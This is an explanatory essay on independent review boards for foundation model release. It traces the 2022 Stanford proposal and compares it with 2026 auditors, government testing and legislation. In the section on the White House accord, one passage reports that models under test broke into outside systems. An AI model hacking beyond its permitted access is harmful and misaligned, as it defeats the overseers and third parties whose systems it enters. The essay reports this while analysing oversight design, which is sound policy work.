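# Independent review boards for foundation model release: members, conflicts of interest and who decides

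## The 2022 proposal for a shared review board

A release review board is a group of reviewers from several organisations that examines a proposal to give outsiders access to an AI model and advises the model's developer, which makes the final decision. Medicine has long had boards that must approve studies on people before they begin. The idea is newer in AI, where its best-known version is a blog post, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published it on 17 May 2022. Liang, a computer scientist, directed the centre, and Reich is a political philosopher. The four offered the board as a sketch and said that its success would depend on details they had yet to work out.

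### Foundation models and what there is to release

The term "foundation model" also comes from Stanford. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included BERT, a language model that Google had built into its search engine, and GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers leave such models unfinished so that others can adapt them. A firm that wants a tool for sorting contracts or answering patients' questions adapts an existing model because most firms cannot afford to train a comparable one from scratch.

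A foundation model's abilities emerge from training and sometimes surprise its developers. GPT-3, for example, could take on a new task from a description in plain language, though its developers had not trained it specifically for that. A developer therefore cannot list in advance everything its model will do, well or badly. A model's flaws also pass to everything that others build on it, and Bommasani and colleagues observed that almost all the leading language systems of 2021 were adaptations of a few models. A developer's choice about release thus affects people who have never dealt with that developer, such as a job applicant whose application goes through a biased screening tool.

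Release is any step that gives people outside the developer access to a model or its parts. Liang and colleagues sort the parts into direct and indirect assets. Direct assets let someone use the existing model. In the tightest arrangement, the developer runs an outside researcher's test and returns the results. This keeps oversight strong, but researchers must wait for the developer's staff to handle every request, and interactive research becomes impossible. An API is looser. Outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can monitor the traffic and cut a user off. Access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is looser still. It lets researchers do work that an API does not support, such as inventing new methods of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The developer can provide this access without letting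 researchers download the weights, by hosting them in an environment it controls.

Indirect assets let someone understand how a model was made, or build another. They are the paper that describes the model, the code, the training data and the computing power. Liang and colleagues count the paper as a form of release because a detailed enough one could let a rich organisation reproduce the model, though they add that in practice papers leave out too much for that.

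A developer can restrict or shut down access to a model it hosts, such as through an API, but it cannot take back weights once it has published them, and malicious users can ignore the terms of use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) both call open release irreversible, and the 2023 paper gives this as a reason to assess the risks especially carefully before release.

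The developer also chooses who gets access. Liang and colleagues describe three rings of people: colleagues whom the developer knows and trusts, people who answer a public call and are approved by the developer, and the general public. Trust decreases and diversity increases from the inner ring to the outer one. Their proposed board belongs to the middle ring. In a staged release, a developer moves outwards through the rings, or from weaker assets to stronger ones, one step at a time. Liang and colleagues argue that each step should wait until certain conditions are met, such as outsiders having had time to analyse the model and the model having passed some safety standard. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) uses the term in a narrower sense, to mean publishing a small model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse is found.

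The developer's job continues after release, and Liang and colleagues compare it to maintaining software. In their view, researchers should be able to report failures publicly, as programmers file bug reports, and the developer should notify everyone downstream when it changes or retires a model.

Release is therefore a matter of degree, a point Liang and colleagues took from a commentary by Sastry, Stanford CRFM's *In response to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021). In May 2022, developers' approaches to release differed widely. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project, which Hugging Face led, favoured broadly open release. OpenAI favoured staged release and gave the general public only an API. Microsoft offered an API to selected academics. For their largest models, Google and DeepMind had released only papers.

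Those positions are now out of date. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by December 2025 many developers released models in stages, starting with internal use, then trusted outside testers, trials on live users and a launch in some products or countries before general availability. Seven developers in the index disclosed their stages.

### The staged release board of 2021

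OpenAI had tried staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, an earlier text generator. It published a version with 124 million parameters, held back the training data and the larger versions, and used the delay to test for bias and prepare for misuse. The full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, followed later that year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's work on staged release and internal review with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and other organisations, some of which were already trying out such processes.

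Two years later, Bommasani and colleagues judged that testing had exposed only some of GPT-2's capabilities and limitations. They wanted independent auditors to examine models during a staged release, but saw a problem in deciding who would choose the auditors. A developer that picks its own early testers can be accused of favouritism and of managing public opinion of its product. Testers may also fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party, either a "staged release board" or federal auditors, choose the testers and ensure that they came from a wide range of disciplines and sectors.

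The 2021 report's suggestion takes up a few sentences and doesn't include a procedure, but it clearly has the neutral party decide who gets early access. The developer would still choose whether to run a staged release at all. The 2022 post, published nine months later, returns the choice of recipients to the developer. Its four authors were all among the 2021 report's many authors.

The 2021 report was also fairly unconcerned about release itself. It argued that groups able to mount large disinformation or hacking campaigns could probably build a comparable model anyway, so withholding one would mainly hinder people who lacked the means, such as spammers, writers of fake reviews and students who cheat. It judged that the benefit of having many more people probe the model outweighed those harms. The 2022 post is more cautious because it considers models that did not yet exist.

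### The case against each developer deciding alone

Liang and colleagues gave two reasons for objecting to each developer setting its release policy independently, though they did not expect developers to converge on a single policy.

One concern was that a single developer could do significant harm to individuals and society by releasing a powerful and unsafe technology, however careful its competitors had been. The authors acknowledged that readers might find the models of 2022 too weak to justify much restriction. They based their argument on the pace of development, which made it uncertain what the next models could do.

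Liang and colleagues' other reason was that developers had a lot to learn from one another. Because nobody knew how severe the risks were, shared practices would save each developer from having to invent its own and keep society from suffering the same harms again. They tied this to a collective action problem in which commercial pressure to move quickly leads companies in general to spend too little on responsible development, and argued that more cooperation and openness could counter that.

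A month later, in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Liang emphasised legitimacy instead. He objected to each organisation coming up with its own answer to a question that affects everyone, which he compared to making decisions about the climate unilaterally. He did not necessarily object to individual release decisions. The legitimacy argument is harder to answer than the other two, because a developer can respond to the worry about harm by testing more, and to the worry about duplicated effort by publishing what it learns, but it would still be deciding alone.

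Liang and colleagues thought it essential that outside researchers from many institutions, cultures and disciplines examine foundation models, because no organisation can foresee every use of a model that others will adapt. But a wide release, even one aimed at researchers, could let somebody deploy a model without safeguards. They expected this tension to persist, so they proposed a review board to manage it.

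### How the board would have worked

The board was to judge researchers' requests for access. In their opening paragraph, Liang and colleagues define release, for the purposes of the post, as research access. They exclude deployment to users for testing and feedback, as well as deployment to end users in products. Citing the post as a plan for approving commercial launches goes well beyond what they proposed.

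The workflow has five steps:

1. The developer posts a call for proposals, saying which models are available and which research on them it considers most critical.
2. A researcher submits a proposal that sets out the goals of the research, the type of access it needs and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal and deliberates, perhaps with further input from the researcher.
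4. The developer, on the basis of the board's recommendation, makes the final decision to approve, reject or defer.
5. If the developer approves, it releases the assets to the researcher.

Proposals would be two or three pages long to keep the workload light. Each would explain why the research was important and what it would teach if it succeeded, state the computing budget, and include an ethics statement on the possible harms and how the researcher planned to reduce them. Results from a smaller model would strengthen a proposal. A researcher who had sent the same proposal to another developer would link the two submissions so that reviewers could coordinate.

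The chairs of the board then assign the proposal to at least three reviewers from the board, including the developer. Each reviewer judges the scientific merit of the idea, its importance, and how robust the ethics statement is. The authors admit that importance is subjective and allow reviewers to favour work on safety and bias. Reviewers can question the researcher during the review, as some machine-learning conferences already allowed, and the exchange may lead to a different type of access and a revised proposal. The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer. The developer makes the final decision and may depart from the recommendation, but the wider community would know if it did.

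The developer is thus both a reviewer and the one who decides. The authors expected the discussion to reverse the developer's initial view in some cases. They asked that the other members have technical and ethical knowledge, represent the wider community and not be dominated by developers.

The proposal did not settle how much the public would see beyond the fact of a departure. Liang and colleagues listed questions that conferences have debated for years, such as whether to publish reviews and whether researchers and reviewers should know each other's names, and left the answers to the board. They advised being transparent by default and keeping things confidential only for compelling reasons.

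Participation was voluntary, and the post gave reasons to take part. A developer would get advice from a body it trusted, a structured way to ask outside researchers for help, and relief from being solely responsible for release standards. Researchers would get a way to access models and guidance on handling them responsibly. These benefits would appeal to a developer already inclined to share with some people and not others, but they offer little to other developers. The process starts only when a developer posts a call, so the board has no role when a developer shares nothing or publishes its weights for anyone to download. In 2022 Google and DeepMind were close to the first case and EleutherAI was close to the second. The post's first concern was that a single actor might release something dangerous, but such a developer could bypass the board and would be constrained only by norms strong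 enough to bind developers outside the process.

### Letting norms grow out of decisions

Liang and colleagues were counting on such norms, which they expected to emerge from a series of board decisions. They proposed that the board consider individual requests rather than write a release policy. Each request would come from one researcher who wanted a specific form of access to a specific model, for a specific purpose and at a specific time. They called this concreteness crucial because it makes benefits and risks much easier to reason about.

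The 2021 report supports the first half of this. Bommasani and colleagues repeatedly noted that foundation models are hard to judge in the abstract, because people can adapt them to any number of unforeseen systems. They found it easier to reason about a specific system with specific users. Research requests are easier to judge for the same reason. It is nearly impossible to answer whether GPT-3 is safe to release, but three reviewers could decide in an afternoon whether a named team should be able to query it to find out how much of its training data it has memorised.

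Liang and colleagues also favoured a procedure over a fixed policy because the future was uncertain. They expected that the models of 2027 might be unrecognisable to people in 2022, and that a developer's abilities and commitments could change as well. A procedure could keep producing answers as the models changed, while a fixed policy would become outdated. They linked this to democracy, by which they meant fair procedures for governing together, not the popular sense of "democratising" AI by giving everybody access.

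The weaker half of the proposal is the step from decisions to norms. Courts can build up law case by case because they publish their reasons and later courts feel bound by them. The post asks for openness by default but does not require the board to publish its reasons or be guided by its earlier decisions. A pattern would also take a fair number of cases, from several developers, to emerge, and it would cover only research access. Even many sensible rulings on which academics may query a model would give little guidance on whether to sell it to the public, since a sale involves no research plan to read and no single applicant to hold to an ethics statement.

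### What became of the proposal

The board appears never to have been set up. The web and the research literature contain no charter, list of members or decision on a request. A developer and a few academics could have tried the scheme in private, but that would have gone against the openness the proposal recommended.

They promoted the proposal for a few weeks. In Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview of 22 June, Reich cited the call for a review board as an example of a profession setting norms before a scandal forces it to. He took gene editing as the example to follow. Scientists in that field had agreed on a moratorium on editing human embryos, eggs and sperm, and when a researcher broke it, colleagues shut him out of meetings and journals. Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist who had been shut out in the same way for building a model. He and Liang had just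 tried something similar. The Gradient records that on 21 June they circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker had trained on posts from an abusive message board, and that hundreds of people signed it. Public censure can also build norms from particular cases, and it needs neither a board nor the developer's consent, but it comes after the release.

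Liang was already considering other measures. When he and Potts discussed a statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs on deploying language models, he suggested safety standards that a model must pass before deployment and public pledges like those countries make on carbon emissions. Asked whether his centre might act as an independent auditor, he said this was possible but that the centre had no staff for it. Stanford HAI's summary of the conversation, *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), lists the review proposal among the centre's policy ideas and describes benchmarking as the centre's focus at the time.

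That focus lasted into 2023, when Liang told Guo in *No Priors 107, with Percy Liang* that the centre was developing norms "starting with transparency", which he called necessary but not sufficient. He also described a large evaluation project that had tested 30 language models, some of them open and others available through the APIs of companies including OpenAI, Cohere and Microsoft. Researchers at the centre had evidently found ways to study these models without a shared board to consider their requests. Liang said companies were becoming less open because the models were expensive to train and gave their owners a competitive advantage, and because of safety concerns. He did not mention the board, but the same commercial motive would make a developer slow to post a call for proposals.

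The concern behind the 2022 proposal outlasted the proposal itself. In *Percy Liang: Transparency for Foundation Models*, at the end of 2023, Liang was still asking who decides how these models are built and governed, and still answering that the process must be legitimate. He was now applying this idea to the values that developers train into their models, and his practical proposals were an index of developers' transparency and better evaluation. Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that the centre did appoint a five-member board that December, but to advise on the index.

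Other researchers continued to discuss review boards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which argues for protecting people who test models in the public interest, lists them among the proposals for letting independent third parties select researchers. That description fits the staged release board of 2021 better than the 2022 design, which left the final decision to the developer. Developers have kept the power to select. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still described them as deciding who receives access to their models and in what form.

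## Whether a shared board is the right kind of outside check

Anyone founding a release review board in December 2026 has to first decide whether a board is the right instrument. When Liang and colleagues proposed theirs in 2022, they had few alternatives to compare it with. Companies and governments have since adopted or proposed several other checks. A company can hire an outside auditor or make a committee of its own directors responsible. A government can test a model before release or forbid release until a regulator approves. The table compares these options with a shared board based on the 2022 design, which could serve more than one developer.

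| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewers | Who pays | What they see | When they act | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared board | The board's chairs, though the developer is always one of the reviewers | Left to the founder | A short proposal and the applicant's answers | Before each grant of access | No, they advise |
| Hired auditor | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | When the contract says | Not unless the developer agrees to it |
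| Committee of directors | The company's board of directors | The company | Reports from staff and auditors | At its meetings | Yes, if the directors overrule management |
| Government testing | The government | The public | The model | Before release | Not under the current US order |
| Legal approval | The regulator | The public, or applicants through fees | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Before release | Yes |

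The founder of a review board should consider who chooses and pays the reviewers as carefully as whether they can stop a release. An auditor who displeases a client may lose the next contract, even if the current one gives extensive access. A member of a shared board has less to fear from any single developer, at least if that developer isn't the only funder.

A shared board reviews one proposed release, while an auditor may review whether a company's safety procedures work in general. Most of the arrangements that companies and legislators adopted in 2026 are of the second kind.

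### Auditors and directors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later statements name SpaceX instead. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

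The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to make sure its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls, and makes sure the company acts on those reports.

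The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the directors' committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies face no clear penalty for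 missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

None of this requires anyone to judge a particular release. An auditor could find in March that a company's monitoring works as intended, and the company could launch a dangerous model in April without contradicting the audit. The monitoring might well have detected the danger, but management would still decide what to do about it. The White House now says the auditor's task is to "monitor model safety", which is broader than the accord's wording about whether controls work. The contracts companies sign this month will probably determine which description is accurate. If they become public, reading them before designing a board would help a founder avoid duplicating the auditor's work.

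Unlike the other reviewers, the directors' committee can overrule a chief executive, so it could delay or cancel a launch. But directors answer for the company's fortunes, so even those who are independent of management are not independent of the company. They also depend on what others report to them. Developers do sometimes stop themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. An outside check matters most when a company would not stop itself.

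The same reporters observed that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents, in which models under test had broken into outside systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, also of the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on better safety measures. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration had not said how it would enforce the commitments, and quoted Zuckerberg calling them a start.

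On the day of the signing, Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The four layers give no company a role in checking another. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

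That arrangement could grow into something closer to a shared board. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American finance has such a body in FINRA, which writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. An AI version might be able to discipline its members, which the 2022 board could not do. But Liang and colleagues wanted a board that developers did not dominate, and an organisation founded by industry leaders would start out dominated by them. It would also gain little official authority from the task force, which has no basis in statute, according to *Trump names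 four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In early October the task force was still due to report on AI risks and government oversight within 120 days, according to *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (The Business Times, 2026).

### Audits that a law requires

Illinois has gone further than the accord. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's new law, SB 315, as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer in Illinois therefore cannot choose to go without an auditor, which removes one weakness of a voluntary scheme. But yearly audits are not tied to launches, so a company may release several models between them.

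Like Illinois, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will identify and manage severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should publish and follow such frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state regulation. These rules mostly concern how a company works in general.

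Congress has considered audits as well. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a House draft of June 2026 under which "independent verification organizations" would audit frontier developers. The auditors would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Developers would have to report any potential hazard an auditor found. Each violation of the law would carry a civil penalty of $1 million. Industry critics objected to both the audits and the data developers would have to share.

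Licensing limits which firms a developer can hire, but those firms still have an incentive to please their clients, since a developer could choose the most lenient one. Legislators evidently saw the risk. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent of the companies it audits, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The commentary connects this requirement to lessons from finance. A shared board would need the same scrutiny once developers were paying for it.

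### Testing before release

Government testing does concern a single release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets AI companies submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before public release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days. Politico described the cut as a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order states that the process is voluntary and creates no licence, permit or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). Within days OpenAI said it would take part (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026).

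Unlike a shared board of academics, government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. They also examine the model itself, whereas the 2022 board would mostly have examined a short document about it. They don't depend on the developer for their pay. But their view is narrower. The June order grew out of security concerns, and a tester who checks whether a model helps with hacking may have little to contribute on whether a hiring tool built on that model will treat older applicants fairly.

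A mandatory test can still be weak. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. The founder of a review board faces the same problem. If the board's silence counts as consent after thirty days, an understaffed board will approve releases it has not finished reviewing. Without a deadline, it could hold up releases for months, and developers would stop submitting them.

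The European Union relies more on private evaluators. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

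Because these evaluations assess a particular model, they are closer to a shared board than the American accord is. But the developer still picks the evaluator and draws the conclusion. The exception for failed searches also suggests a shortage of qualified people, which a shared pool of reviewers might ease. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission has stronger powers under the Act itself. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Those powers mainly apply to models already on the market, so they are closer to a product recall than to a release review.

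### Approval as a legal requirement

Only a legal requirement for approval would put the final decision outside the company. As of early December 2026, Congress had several proposals for such a requirement but had passed none. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a certain level of computing power to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A Senate draft from September 2026 combined a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

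Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious bills as of 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they ask of a developer with an ordinary release:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
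- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

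Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That seems inconsistent with the June order, which disclaims any approval requirement. Their claim is plausible if they mean that a large developer would find it awkward to release a model over the government's objection. But that awkwardness would not legally prevent a release, and a company with little federal business might not feel it.

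Medicine has two precedents for approval: the research ethics board, which usually sits at the institution running the study, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug based on the company's own trials. Company fees cover part of the cost of the FDA's reviews. Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas, in a 2026 working paper on SSRN, take both bodies as models for reviewing AI. An ethics board reviews a study's plan to protect participants, whereas the FDA reviews results to protect everyone who might later take the drug. An AI release board would need to protect the wider public, as the FDA does. The 2022 design has procedures closer to those of an ethics board, and less power than either body.

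If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a shared board would be much less necessary for the most advanced models, though it could still help developers prepare their applications or review models below the threshold. Until then, a founder should plan on releases not needing approval from any American authority.

### Evidence that outside reviewers change projects

A board that can only advise has to persuade, so a founder needs to know whether outside reviewers do change projects. The best evidence comes from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) described in *Ethics and Society Review*. Stanford created it because research ethics boards, under US federal rules, protect the people who take part in a study but don't consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Much AI research involves no human subjects, so it could go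 ahead at a university without anyone asking how it might harm society.

Researchers applying for grants from a large AI programme at the university had to complete the review before they could receive their money. They wrote a statement of the risks their project posed to society and to groups within it, and explained how they would reduce them. The programme judged scientific merit separately. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines then read the statements and could send back questions and suggestions. The panel aimed to improve the projects and worked with researchers until it could support them.

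In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported every proposal. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the lack of affected people in the research plan, dual use (the chance that someone could use the work to cause harm) and who was represented in the data.

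Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the researchers afterwards. Fifty-eight per cent said the review had influenced their project's design (95 per cent confidence interval: 37 to 77 per cent). All respondents were willing to submit future projects (87 to 100 per cent). The intervals are wide because only about two dozen people answered.

This is encouraging, but it relies on researchers' accounts of their own projects, and they had reason to be polite about a process that their next grant might depend on. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the panel's comments from the effect of having to write the statement. Some researchers may have changed their plans before any panellist read the statement. If so, a developer could get part of the benefit from a good internal form, without a board. Nobody measured whether the changes in design reduced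 harm.

At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, ethical review could lead to a paper's rejection. In 2020 the conference let technical reviewers flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and ethics specialists then read those that had enough technical merit to be accepted. *What we learned from the NeurIPS 2020 reviewing process* (2020), by the conference's programme chairs, reports that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went through this review. The conference rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting their account of the work's broader impact or removing a potentially harmful dataset.

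Removing a dataset is a concrete change, so it is better evidence than a survey answer. NeurIPS could insist on the removal because researchers badly want their papers accepted. But it could not stop them from publishing elsewhere, and many machine-learning papers are already online by the time a conference considers them. NeurIPS therefore had more control over its own endorsement than over the release of the work.

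### Why a grant is easier to review than a launch

At Stanford, the review panel's partner controlled the funding, so a researcher who ignored the panel would not get the money. The 2022 board has the same advantage in its original job, because an academic who wants access to a model must satisfy the developer that controls it. The Stanford evidence therefore supports that job fairly well. It gives much less support to a board that reviews commercial launches. The developer is then the applicant, and it already has the model, the computers and the customers, so the board can withhold only its approval.

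Timing makes this worse. A grant panel reviews a plan, which a team can change in a few afternoons. By the time a developer proposes a launch, it has paid for the training and perhaps announced a date. Advice to collect different training data would have been useful a year earlier but is now close to useless. A board could ask to see projects before training starts, but developers guard those plans closely and would have to share them with people from other organisations.

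Grant projects are also smaller than product launches. The panel could discuss what one team would do with one dataset, whereas a product may reach hundreds of millions of people who will use it for purposes that no proposal lists. A commercial launch also lacks the single researcher and stated purpose that kept cases manageable in the 2022 design. Stanford's board eventually supported every proposal, and a board with that record would not reassure people about a launch, because they would want to know that it could reject one.

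The founder of a board to review launches therefore needs a substitute for the grant. A large customer might refuse to buy a model the board had not reviewed, or an insurer might charge more to cover it. The developer could also bind itself in advance, as Meta did when it agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Without such an arrangement, developers will probably follow only the advice they would have taken anyway.

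### The case for and against sharing

Even a board with no power over launches might be worth having for its expertise. According to Duball, Trump told reporters in September that these models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. He meant this as a reason for self-policing, but it is also a reason to pool the outsiders who can. A proper review might call for a virologist, a security researcher, someone who studies labour markets and someone who speaks the languages in which a model performs badly. Few developers could keep all of them busy. A shared board could call on each when a case needed it, and a small developer would get the same reviewers as Google.

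A shared board also lets reviewers compare developers. The six signatories of the accord will hire their own auditors, who may apply different standards until the companies agree on common ones. One auditor could pass a model that another would have failed, and nobody outside would know. Members of a shared board would see several developers' cases and could ask why one developer had skipped a test that the rest had run. The board has this advantage only if several developers submit cases; with a single client, it would be hard to distinguish from an advisory panel.

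A shared board would also make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly reviewer. Under the 2022 design, the developer doesn't choose its fellow reviewers. Developers now pick their own external testers and, under the accord, will pick their own auditors. Outside experts have also begun to review developers' assessments of their models' risks, by arrangement with those developers. A developer that expected a hostile review from a shared board could still decline to submit the release or leave the scheme, but that would be visible, unlike a quiet decision to hire a more agreeable auditor.

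Developers' main objection is likely to be delay. The cut in the government's review window from 90 days to 30 gives some idea of how little delay the industry will tolerate, and a panel of part-time academics would struggle to review a complicated model in 30 days. Developers also release minor updates all the time. A board that tried to review everything would soon be approving releases unread, so the board would have to review only those that add a serious new capability or substantially widen access, and work to a deadline it could meet.

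The shared board, hired auditors and the government's voluntary testers all have weak power, so that weakness is not much of a reason to prefer the auditors or testers to the board. It is a reason to prefer legislation if the main worry is a reckless developer, who could bypass a voluntary board however expert its members were.

The risk specific to a shared board is capture, in which the companies under review gain control over the reviewers. If developers win over the board through its funding or appointments, every review it conducts is suspect, whereas if one company wins over its own separate auditor, the other companies' auditors may still do their job. Each developer can also point to the captured board's approval as proof of responsibility. An honest board can fail in a similar way, because reviewers who work together for years come to worry about the same dangers and overlook the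 same ones. Regular meetings between competitors about when to release their products also raise questions of competition law.

A founder should not offer the board as a replacement for auditors or government tests. Auditors are better placed to establish whether a company's monitoring works, and government testers are better placed to measure how much a model could help someone planning an attack. Neither decides whether, given those findings, a particular group of people should get a particular kind of access now. Competent people disagree on that judgement, and a mixed group that can see the test results can contribute to it.

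The argument for a shared board is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The developer cannot take them back, so a month is a short time to wait for the board's opinion. A developer that launches through an API can correct a mistake the following week, so the same wait may do more harm than good.

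## What the board reviews and what it must be shown

Reviewers on the 2022 board would have read short research proposals. A board that also reviews product launches or the publication of weights has to judge the model itself, which takes far more material. How much more depends on who will get access and whether the developer can revoke that access.

### Four kinds of release

When a single research team requests access to a model, the board mostly assesses the researchers and their plans. It needs to know what they want to find out, why a weaker form of access would not be enough, and how they will keep the model and any dangerous results secure. If the team breaks the terms, the developer can end its access.

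Limited access for vetted users, such as a few companies trying a model before its launch, comes without a research plan for the board to review. The board has to judge how the users were vetted and whether the developer would notice misuse and act on it. It can miss this kind of release if its review starts only when the developer announces something. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that some customers had Claude Mythos Preview well before Anthropic published the risk discussion its own policy required.

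Nobody vets the users in a general launch, so the evidence has to cover the model, its safeguards, and what careless or hostile people might do with it. Withdrawing the product later does not undo harm already done. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that users also find abilities that testers missed, sometimes by connecting a model to other software. A board should therefore approve a launch for a limited period and then review it again.

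Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and safeguards that run on the developer's servers no longer apply. The board therefore needs more than good results on the launch tests. It has to ask how dangerous the model would be without those safeguards, both now and with the tools people will have in a few years.

| Release | What the board has to judge | Evidence | Time | What the developer can undo |
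|---|---|---|---|---|
| One research team | Whether this study justifies this access | Research plan, ethics statement, security arrangements | A week or two | It can end the team's access |
| Vetted users | Whether vetting and monitoring would catch misuse | Selection rules, test results, a trial of the monitoring | Several weeks | It can cut users off |
| General launch | Whether the model and its safeguards are safe enough for anyone | A full file and a chance to run tests | Months, starting before the developer sets a date | It can withdraw the product, but harm already done remains |
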